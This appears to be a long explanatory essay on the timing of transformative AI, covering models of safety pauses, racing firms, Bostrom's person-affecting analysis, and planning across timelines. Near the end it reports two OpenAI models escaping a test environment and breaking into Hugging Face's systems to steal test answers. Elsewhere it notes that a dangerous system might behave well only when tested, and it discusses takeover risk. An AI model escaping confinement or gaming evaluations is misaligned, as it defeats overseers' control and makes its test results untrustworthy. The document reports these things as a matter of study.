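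All these results rest on judgements, not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year of permissible delay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also bases the assumed productivity of safety research on the group's guess that strict outside assessment would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give much lower median estimates of the risk, from 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk were lower and the ceiling fell in proportion, the minimum productivities would stay the same, but there would be less risk for the delay to remove. If the period took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss from the year-long policy would rise from 13 to 43 percent of five-year services.

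In the model's basic scenario, an early pause is better than a late one. As in Binder's rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if the protection it adds outweighs the exposure during that month. At the beginning of the period, a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and the existing AI system is not yet very dangerous. By the sixteenth month, the existing system is so dangerous, and so little of the period remains, that waiting another month does more harm than good.

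That conclusion depends on whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what people learn early on becomes useless, the best time to begin a year-long pause is after about nine months. Starting then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the 30 percent chance if the pause starts at once.

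If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can make matters worse by keeping dangerous models in use for longer. In that case, one set of limits on computing power that delays the end of the period by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But a 12-month pause at the very start still lowers it by about 5 points, because computing power builds up during the pause and the laboratory then passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous stages. This benefit would shrink or disappear if rapid development were dangerous in itself.

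### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

A society may also wait to find out how dangerous AI is, even if it cannot reduce the danger. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is harmless and −150 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 30 percent. Adopting it at once is worth 25 on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150). Suppose also that a few years of study would reveal whether it is harmful but use up a fifth of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 56 on average (0.7 × 80), because the society adopts the technology only if it is harmless.

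Waiting has an advantage because the harm is permanent. If people could withdraw the technology as soon as it caused trouble, and lose only 10, adopting it at once would be worth 67. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman as showing that delaying a transformative technology with large costs and benefits can be best if the costs are partly irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case because nobody can reverse it. Many other harms from AI, such as those caused by a badly designed tutoring program, are easy to reverse and give little reason to wait.

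For waiting to be worthwhile, people must also learn something from it. Joshua Gans has studied how quickly to adopt AI while society is still learning about its harms. Delay is useful if studying a system in a laboratory can reveal the harms. If they appear only when many people use the system, a society that refuses to use it will know no more about them in ten years than it does now, and a limited release would be more informative. Gans also cites work by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo on speed limits that adapt as evidence arrives. They show that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows in advance how the evidence will arrive.

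### When nobody chooses the date

The analysis so far assumes that a single planner or regulator sets the date. In practice several companies and governments are developing AI, and each may prefer a different date from the one that is best for everyone. Suppose a government cares only about its own survival and thinks it faces a 1 percent chance each year of destruction in a war that the rest of humanity would survive. If safety research lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year, then under Binder's rule the government will launch once the risk falls to about 9 percent, whereas the best launch risk for humanity in the earlier illustration was 1 percent. Sharing safety research could then backfire, because a new technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 8 percent might persuade the government to launch immediately instead of waiting.

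Companies have a further reason to hurry, because each loses business when its rival gets ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. The more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and each keeps earning from what it has built. If its rival's technology stays fixed, a firm gains from continuing as long as further progress raises its profits at a faster rate than it adds risk. For example, the firm continues if another month would raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of disaster.

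When each firm in the race can see at once that the other has stopped, the firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. At that upper limit, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. But even the monopolist's stopping point may be too late for society, because the firms count their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else.

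The limit can disappear if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then fall behind for a long time before its rival stops too. If the delay is long enough, both firms can continue until disaster is certain, because neither would do better by changing only its own plan. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still rather stop second, so both may go somewhat too far.

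Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would both be willing to stop at once, but each suspects that the other might never be willing to stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, the race always ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms could either stop immediately or race endlessly. Better monitoring can at first make things worse at these middling levels, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

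*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and carries more risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. They have some reason to race, because a firm that drops out may still suffer if a rival causes a disaster.

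Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected date forward, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of disaster changes direction at the critical size. An earlier date is therefore not always more dangerous, even in a race. They also find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances. Each of these would change the date of AGI by changing the firms' incentives, without anyone having to choose the right year.

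## How long people alive today should want to wait

In the first illustration of the last section, humanity had the best chance of survival if it waited 39 years to launch a superintelligent system. At the present death rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during those years. If superintelligence could have cured them, that wait would have been bad for them, even though it was best for humanity. Bostrom's 2026 paper responds to writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. The paper works out how long people now alive should want to wait if each of them cared only about the length and quality of their own life.

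### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. He gives the average person 40 more years of life without it. With it, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, until an accident or something similar killed them. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. With a launch risk of x, launching raises life expectancy if

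(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even. At that risk, a small chance of a very long life and a large chance of immediate death average out to roughly the 40 years that people would have had anyway. It doesn't follow that anyone should take the gamble. Few people would stake all their savings on a fair coin toss, though that also breaks even on average.

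The break-even risk falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life (1 − 40/60). But the break-even risk can stay high even if the medicine probably won't work. If a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and lives otherwise stay as long as they are now, life expectancy after a success is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77 percent.

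### What a year of waiting costs

People may also be able to launch later, when the risk is lower. In the last section's example of the waiting rule, the hazard of waiting was extinction, at 0.1 percent a year. For one person, the hazard is death from any cause, which Bostrom puts at 2.5 percent a year. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the simple rule now gives a wait of about 9 years instead of 39, and people should launch once the risk falls to about 20 percent instead of 1 percent.

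Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch, and it gives a wait of 9.4 years. The table shows what happens to an average person under his assumptions.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Chance of living until the launch | Chance of surviving the launch too | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 | 29.5% | 88% | 62% | 875 years |
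| 9.4 | 18.6% | 79% | 64% | 910 years |
| 20 | 6.1% | 61% | 57% | 813 years |
| 39 | 0.8% | 38% | 37% | 549 years |

For this person, waiting 39 years is worse than launching at once with a 50 percent risk, because they would probably be dead by the time the launch was almost perfectly safe.

Here are some of Bostrom's best waits for other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
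|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in the last section, very fast safety progress shortens the best wait, and very slow progress often does too. Bostrom concludes that the best wait is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly.

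Bostrom's assumption that 2.5 percent of people die each year makes these waits too short. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8 percent. People can have 40 years left on average and still die at that low rate, because most of them are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Bostrom's formula assumes that a 30-year-old is as likely to die this year as at 75. At the actual death rate, the simple rule gives a wait of about 20 years and a launch risk of about 7 percent. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it would still be well above nine years.

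### Impatience and better lives

Many people care less about their own distant years than about the next few. They may also expect life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. The table shows how these attitudes change the wait that Bostrom finds best in two cases.

| What people value | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
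| Later years less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| The same, if life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| The same, if life after launch is ten times as good | 4.1 years | 3 months |

Discounting alone delays the launch because most of the extra life lies centuries away. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. A launch then offers less than twice what people have now, instead of 35 times as much, and the break-even risk in the now-or-never model drops from 97 to 44 percent. If the medicine also has only a one in ten chance of working, the break-even risk drops to 7 percent. The very high break-even risks therefore apply only if people care about their 900th year as much as about next year, or expect life to become much better.

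If life after the launch is much better, discounting has the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. In the 50 percent case, for someone who expects life to be ten times as good, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about nine years without discounting and four years with 3 percent discounting. But no improvement would justify launching at once in that case, because the better the life ahead, the more it matters to reach it, and a few years of safety research raise the chance of doing so.

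Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect many. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by raising a person's total quality-adjusted, discounted life-years to the power 0.74, a typical value in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least about 60 percent. In the 50 percent case, with life twice as good, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The value of 0.74 comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, so it's a guess when applied to lives of several centuries.

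### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. He therefore treats the years before such a system exists separately from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

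If the system existed today with a 50 percent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 26 percent. With a starting risk of 5 percent the best pause would be 3.6 months, and with 80 percent it would be 6.3 years. The same lengths recur throughout Bostrom's table because they are the points where the assumed rate of progress slows. They support ending a pause when safety research slows down, but they don't show when that will happen. If progress after the first 1.3 years were 10 percent a year instead of 5, the best pause in the 50 percent case would be 4.1 years.

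Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the work that comes before the pause. Suppose the system is 20 years away, the risk would be 50 percent today, and research lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until the system exists. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to pause for 11 months once the system arrives and launch at a risk of about 10 percent. If people could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it now, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost 20 years sooner, at a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it.

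This advice assumes that the burst of safety progress will come even if little research precedes it, and that someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom says it's unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A company with a four-month lead can't pause for 16 months unless its rivals pause too. If they won't, people will have hurried to the most dangerous point and be unable to slow down. He adds that a pause can backfire in many ways and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

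In the basic scenario of Gan's model, discussed in the last section, an early pause was better, partly because the systems already in use late in the period were themselves dangerous. Bostrom favours a late pause because the new system stays out of wide use while researchers study it. He accepts that nearly finished AI could make the world more dangerous during the pause, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If that doubled the death rate during those years, the best length for the pause would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years for a system that starts with an 80 percent risk.

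Researchers may also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because systems that keep passing can be launched sooner. In both, people do better by basing the launch date on test results than by fixing it in advance.

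Such tests can expose a terrible system but not a moderately dangerous one. If a system is equally likely to carry a 10 or a 20 percent risk, one pass only changes the odds to about 53 to 47 in favour of 10 percent. The model also assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as in use, but a dangerous system that behaved well whenever it was tested would pass every time.

### Old and young, poor and secure

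No single date is best for everyone. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's basic formula a person with about ten years left to live should wait only four months and accept a launch risk of 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should want to wait about 27 years, until the risk is near 3 percent, because even in her late forties her yearly chance of dying will be only about 0.3 percent. The first person will almost certainly be dead by then.

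People whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Suppose a comfortable person expects life to become twice as good, and someone in severe poverty expects it to become ten times as good. With 3 percent discounting, the best wait in the 50 percent case is 6.7 years for the comfortable person and 4.1 years for the person in poverty. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are healthy and secure.

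Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier, because they tend to gain from an early launch. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger. This outweighs the younger age of their populations, which might otherwise favour delay.

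The argument is less clear if length of life counts toward how well off someone is. If having fewer years left makes people worse off, the old get priority and the date moves earlier. The date moves later if having lived fewer years makes people worse off, because children then get priority. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let either of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

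He thinks comparing whole lifespans makes more sense. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect shorter total lifespans than today's children, who will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with shorter lives therefore favours an earlier launch in those countries. In poor countries, where many children die very young, he finds the effect hard to work out.

Delay looks much better if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life and further years add little. The young could then lose their normal span if a launch fails, while the old would gain little if it succeeds. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining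 year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about the value of a 400th year. Someone can also believe that dying at 25 is far worse than dying at 80 without thinking that life after 80 is worthless.

Affection between generations probably doesn't settle the conflict. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

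### Countries that don't build it

People in Bolivia and Nigeria face the same risk as people in California from an AI launch that kills everyone, but they might benefit less from a successful one. Bostrom's models assume that a successful launch immediately gives everyone longer lives. He notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper.

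His model can still be used to estimate how much access to the benefits matters. Suppose people in a country without a frontier developer have to wait 20 years after a successful launch before the new medicine reaches them. Without discounting, their break-even risk in the now-or-never model falls only from 97 to 95 percent, because a gain of many centuries is enormous even if it comes late. With 3 percent discounting, it falls from 44 to 21 percent. If they never receive any benefit, no risk is worth taking from their point of view. If AI also destroyed the industries they live on, they would be worse off even after a successful launch.

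People in these countries may nevertheless have the most to gain. Many of them die young of diseases that rich countries already treat, and cheap medicine and advice could improve their lives more than those of people who already have good doctors. The priority argument for an early launch depends heavily on these gains, so it works only if the gains reach them. A binding promise of early access would therefore make the launch fairer and bring the best date for these countries closer to the date that suits the countries building the technology.

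### Future generations and consent

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and his results are sensitive to that choice. One reader of the paper modified the model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 50 percent case, this modest concern for later people roughly doubled the time they could wait, from 9.4 years to about 20, and lowered the risk at which they would launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

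Another critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what follows from one moral view at a time, and that he had studied the impersonal view in other papers. He added that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people in future millennia. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic is right that these differ, and few people, if any, are indifferent to extinction. Most people alive today would therefore probably choose to wait longer than is best on the strict person-affecting view.

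The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for substituting people's wellbeing for what they want. He suspects that an average person, offered the chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1 percent risk of being killed in an AI disaster, would react with disbelief. He also expects readers to conclude from Bostrom's paper that haste is good, while its limited scope lets Bostrom respond to challenges by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Another critic made a similar prediction, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible.

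Häggström points out that some versions of the model favour an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk, but they do so only if safety research achieves nothing. At a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, every version favours waiting several years.

His strongest complaint concerns consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning the matter. When another reader complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can analyse the choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the comparison still fails because a heart patient who chooses a risky operation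 risks only his own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

Other readers objected that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years. In the scenario where an AGI system exists now with a 50 percent risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to 0.07 percent before the launch. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, that pause would be 14.9 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he leaves it out of his main figures.

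In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Bostrom observes that a failed launch might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of failure. But a failure could also leave people alive and miserable, for example under a ruler they could never remove. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the break-even risk in the now-or-never model would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

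### The dispute over footnote 21

In footnote 21, Bostrom says one could treat the launch risk as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where he posted the paper, argued that this remark undermines much of the case. In the now-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that exchange horrifying, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the exchange leaves some people to carry on.

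Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery gives everyone equal chances but leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself.

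The reader accepted the correction but said that the objection also applies to the later models, however much risk remains at launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. By the reader's argument, launching then would be no better or worse than killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

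Bostrom's reply about killing explains why the exchange seems so much worse than the gamble, but not why anyone may impose the gamble on other people. Each person might have a selfish reason to accept a 32 percent risk to their own life, just as they might accept a dangerous operation. But it takes a further argument to show that a company or government may take that risk for everyone, and adding up life-years doesn't provide one.

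### People who would not otherwise exist

A different launch date would also change who is born. Every person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so parents who conceived a month later would have a different child. An early launch would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed if the launch had come later.

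The timing of a launch affects who is later born, which creates what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a hurried launch in 2030 leaves a small group permanently in power, and people born in 2080 have lives that are worth living but narrow and unfree. With a careful launch in 2045, people born in 2080 would have had much better lives. But a woman born into the unfree world can't complain that the early launch made her worse off, because with a later launch she would not have been born. If an outcome can be bad only by being worse for somebody, her life gives no reason to have waited, a conclusion most people find hard to believe.

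Parfit suggested comparing the two groups even though they contain different people. His principle is that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle is impersonal, but it doesn't imply that adding more happy people makes the world better, so someone can accept it and still reject Bostrom's 2003 argument about the trillions of lives lost to each second of delay.

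Even on the strict person-affecting view, the unfree world of 2080 would matter if the new medicine worked, because many people alive today would still be living in it. In Bostrom's models, this would mean a lower quality of life after launch, which usually makes a longer wait worthwhile.

People born before the launch are a more immediate difficulty. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a nine-year wait would add about 1.2 billion people. They have no weight in the models, although a failed launch would kill them too. By the planned date they would be existing people with as much to lose as anyone, and because they would be young, most would gain from waiting longer. Bostrom mentions in another footnote that if the people who control the launch are never very old or very ill, each new group may have its own reasons to put it off again. Continued safety progress would limit how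 long this could go on, because once the launch is nearly safe, even a young person has little to gain from waiting another year.

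## Whether extra time becomes preparation

The case for waiting in the last two sections' models rests on the assumption that each year of waiting makes the launch safer, often by a tenth. Nobody has measured that rate. A later date could prevent a catastrophe if researchers and governments used an extra decade well, but if they wasted it, delay would bring only its drawbacks.

They may not need to use the extra time very well for a delay to be worthwhile. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has set out the arguments for and against restraining AI development. He calculates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and the high end to someone who cares only about people now alive. He thinks the first few years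 of a pause would easily meet this threshold, but that later decades might not.

### Planning without knowing the date

People who can't change when transformative AI arrives may still want to prepare differently for an early arrival than for a late one. The researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) thinks the arrival date should make little difference to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, he estimated that a competent team needs at most about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best idea available at the time. If transformative AI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100. Training new researchers takes longer, so the cutoff for decisions about training is about five years. Wentworth accepted that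 the difference between 10 and 100 years may matter a lot for humanity's survival, but he thought it affects few decisions.

Wentworth's readers raised several objections. One said that AI built within ten years will probably resemble present models, while AI built in thirty may work quite differently, so methods for inspecting present models could become useless. Wentworth agreed that the design matters but thought people should forecast it directly, because the design influences the date and not the other way round. Another reader mentioned research that produces useful results only after many years, such as work on what makes something an agent. Wentworth replied that good basic research usually helps with several problems along the way. A third reader warned against extending the argument from research to policy. This is the most important objection, because a researcher can change projects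 in a week, but a treaty or a new government agency takes years to set up.

The result of Wentworth's own test has also changed since 2022. He said the date matters once there is a substantial chance of AI taking off within about 18 months. Lifland and colleagues forecast a roughly even chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, and anyone who thinks the chance is even half that should already be using the best available ideas. The chance of early arrival therefore matters more for planning than the median date. Moving the median from 2040 to 2050 would change few plans, but raising the chance of arrival within two years from 5 to 40 percent should change many.

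Ord recommends planning for the whole spread of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he puts his median at 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He also discusses former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a 28 percent chance of arrival during the present US presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for later. Under that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of being wrong.

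People will be least ready if AI comes early, so Ord would give early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone justifies. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, while people who already work on AI risk may do too much and so neglect projects that take years to produce results. A book, for instance, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, so a new book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. His median estimate for its arrival is twelve years from now, so a project that takes that long has an even chance of being too late. Work on AI safety also counts for more now, while few people do it. After allowing for the risk of being too late and the greater value of early work, he guesses that if a person's best option would otherwise be one that takes five to ten years,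 it is still the best about half the time.

Ord had concluded in a 2014 essay that people should concentrate first on setting a new field's direction and recruiting people to it, and leave more of the research on specific dangers until later. Work done close to the event is better aimed, because people know more about the danger by then. But a field's direction is easier to change early on, and early recruits can train others.

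### Effort aimed at 2027, 2035 or 2045

Ord's book example accounts only for the chance that the work comes too late. How much good the work does may also depend on the kind of world AI arrives in. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor use "leverage" to mean how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

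MacAskill and Taylor argue that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future it saves. They are objecting to the common view that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage in the earliest scenario, because the danger is greatest and the fewest people will have worked on it. They therefore multiply the reduction in risk by the value of a future without a takeover, which they estimated as the chance of avoiding four other failures and reaching a nearly ideal future. The first figure in each cell is Taylor's and the second is MacAskill's.

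| If AI does not take over, the chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered disease | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
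| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

(For 2045 the essay itself gives totals of 14 and 4.3 percent, but the estimates multiply to 16 and 4.2.)

Both find the future most valuable if AI arrives in 2035. If it arrives in 2027, they fear a sudden intelligence explosion that lets a small group seize power. They think that by 2045 China is as likely to lead as the United States, and that a Chinese lead would be much more likely to leave power with very few people.

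Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or by 1.5 points on MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and officials who can start at once may well manage the larger cut. They doubt that funders can, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or so. Funders should therefore concentrate on dates closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided should tentatively plan for 2045, because humanity is more likely to survive and benefit from their work if transformative AI arrives then.

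Which scenario to plan for depends on the probability of each as well as on leverage. If someone's work would do twice as much good in the 2027 scenario, but the 2035 scenario is three times as likely, they should plan for 2035. Growth in resources also complicates the decision. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by roughly two to six, and eighteen more years by roughly six to 55.

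MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day, with the 2027 scenario leading to the most valuable future. A more basic reason not to treat the table as a case for delay is that they expect a slower and safer transition in the later scenarios partly because AI would have been hard to build. A deliberate pause would not make it any harder. If governments held back a technology that companies already knew how to make, it might arrive in 2035, but the transition could be as sudden as in the 2027 scenario.

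### What a decade of warning produced

A decade has passed since Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, and people have used some of that time to prepare. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Hundreds of people now work in that field, and many governments want to hire them.

But nobody built the means to slow AI down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies said in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

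A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI had a rule for such events. In its safety policy, it pledged to pause development if a model reached a level of risk it calls "critical". But a rule written years ahead is of limited use if people can't agree on when it applies. Several outside experts told Fortune that this incident may have reached the "critical" level. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

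Nolan describes two months in which US officials restricted and released advanced models under few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

Rules that arrive in time can fail for other reasons. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the international convention against such weapons, because the convention had no effective way to check compliance. US controls on chip exports might hold China back for a few years, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. Ord says White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls but were thinking about shorter timelines.

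This record can't show whether a later date would have led to better preparation, because nobody can rerun history with slower AI progress to see whether governments would have built the missing tools or just started later. The timing of the statement suggests that alarming events prompt preparation at least as much as the passage of time does. If so, an early pause might postpone the events that make people prepare. But Anthropic had warned in June, before the disclosure, that the world lacked tools for pacing, so the breach can't be the whole explanation. Successful preparation is also hard to see, since a prevented accident leaves no record. Comparing companies or countries would help only a little, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and react to the same incidents.

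### How much safety research achieves

AI systems now do some safety research themselves, which provides better evidence about how fast it can go. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten known problems, including deception, bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Teams of five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, choose a training method, use it on a small model for about half an hour and receive a score based on several tests. To score well, a method had to improve performance on every test, and a method that damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

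For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

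Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it looks somewhat better than it is. The cost difference is clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

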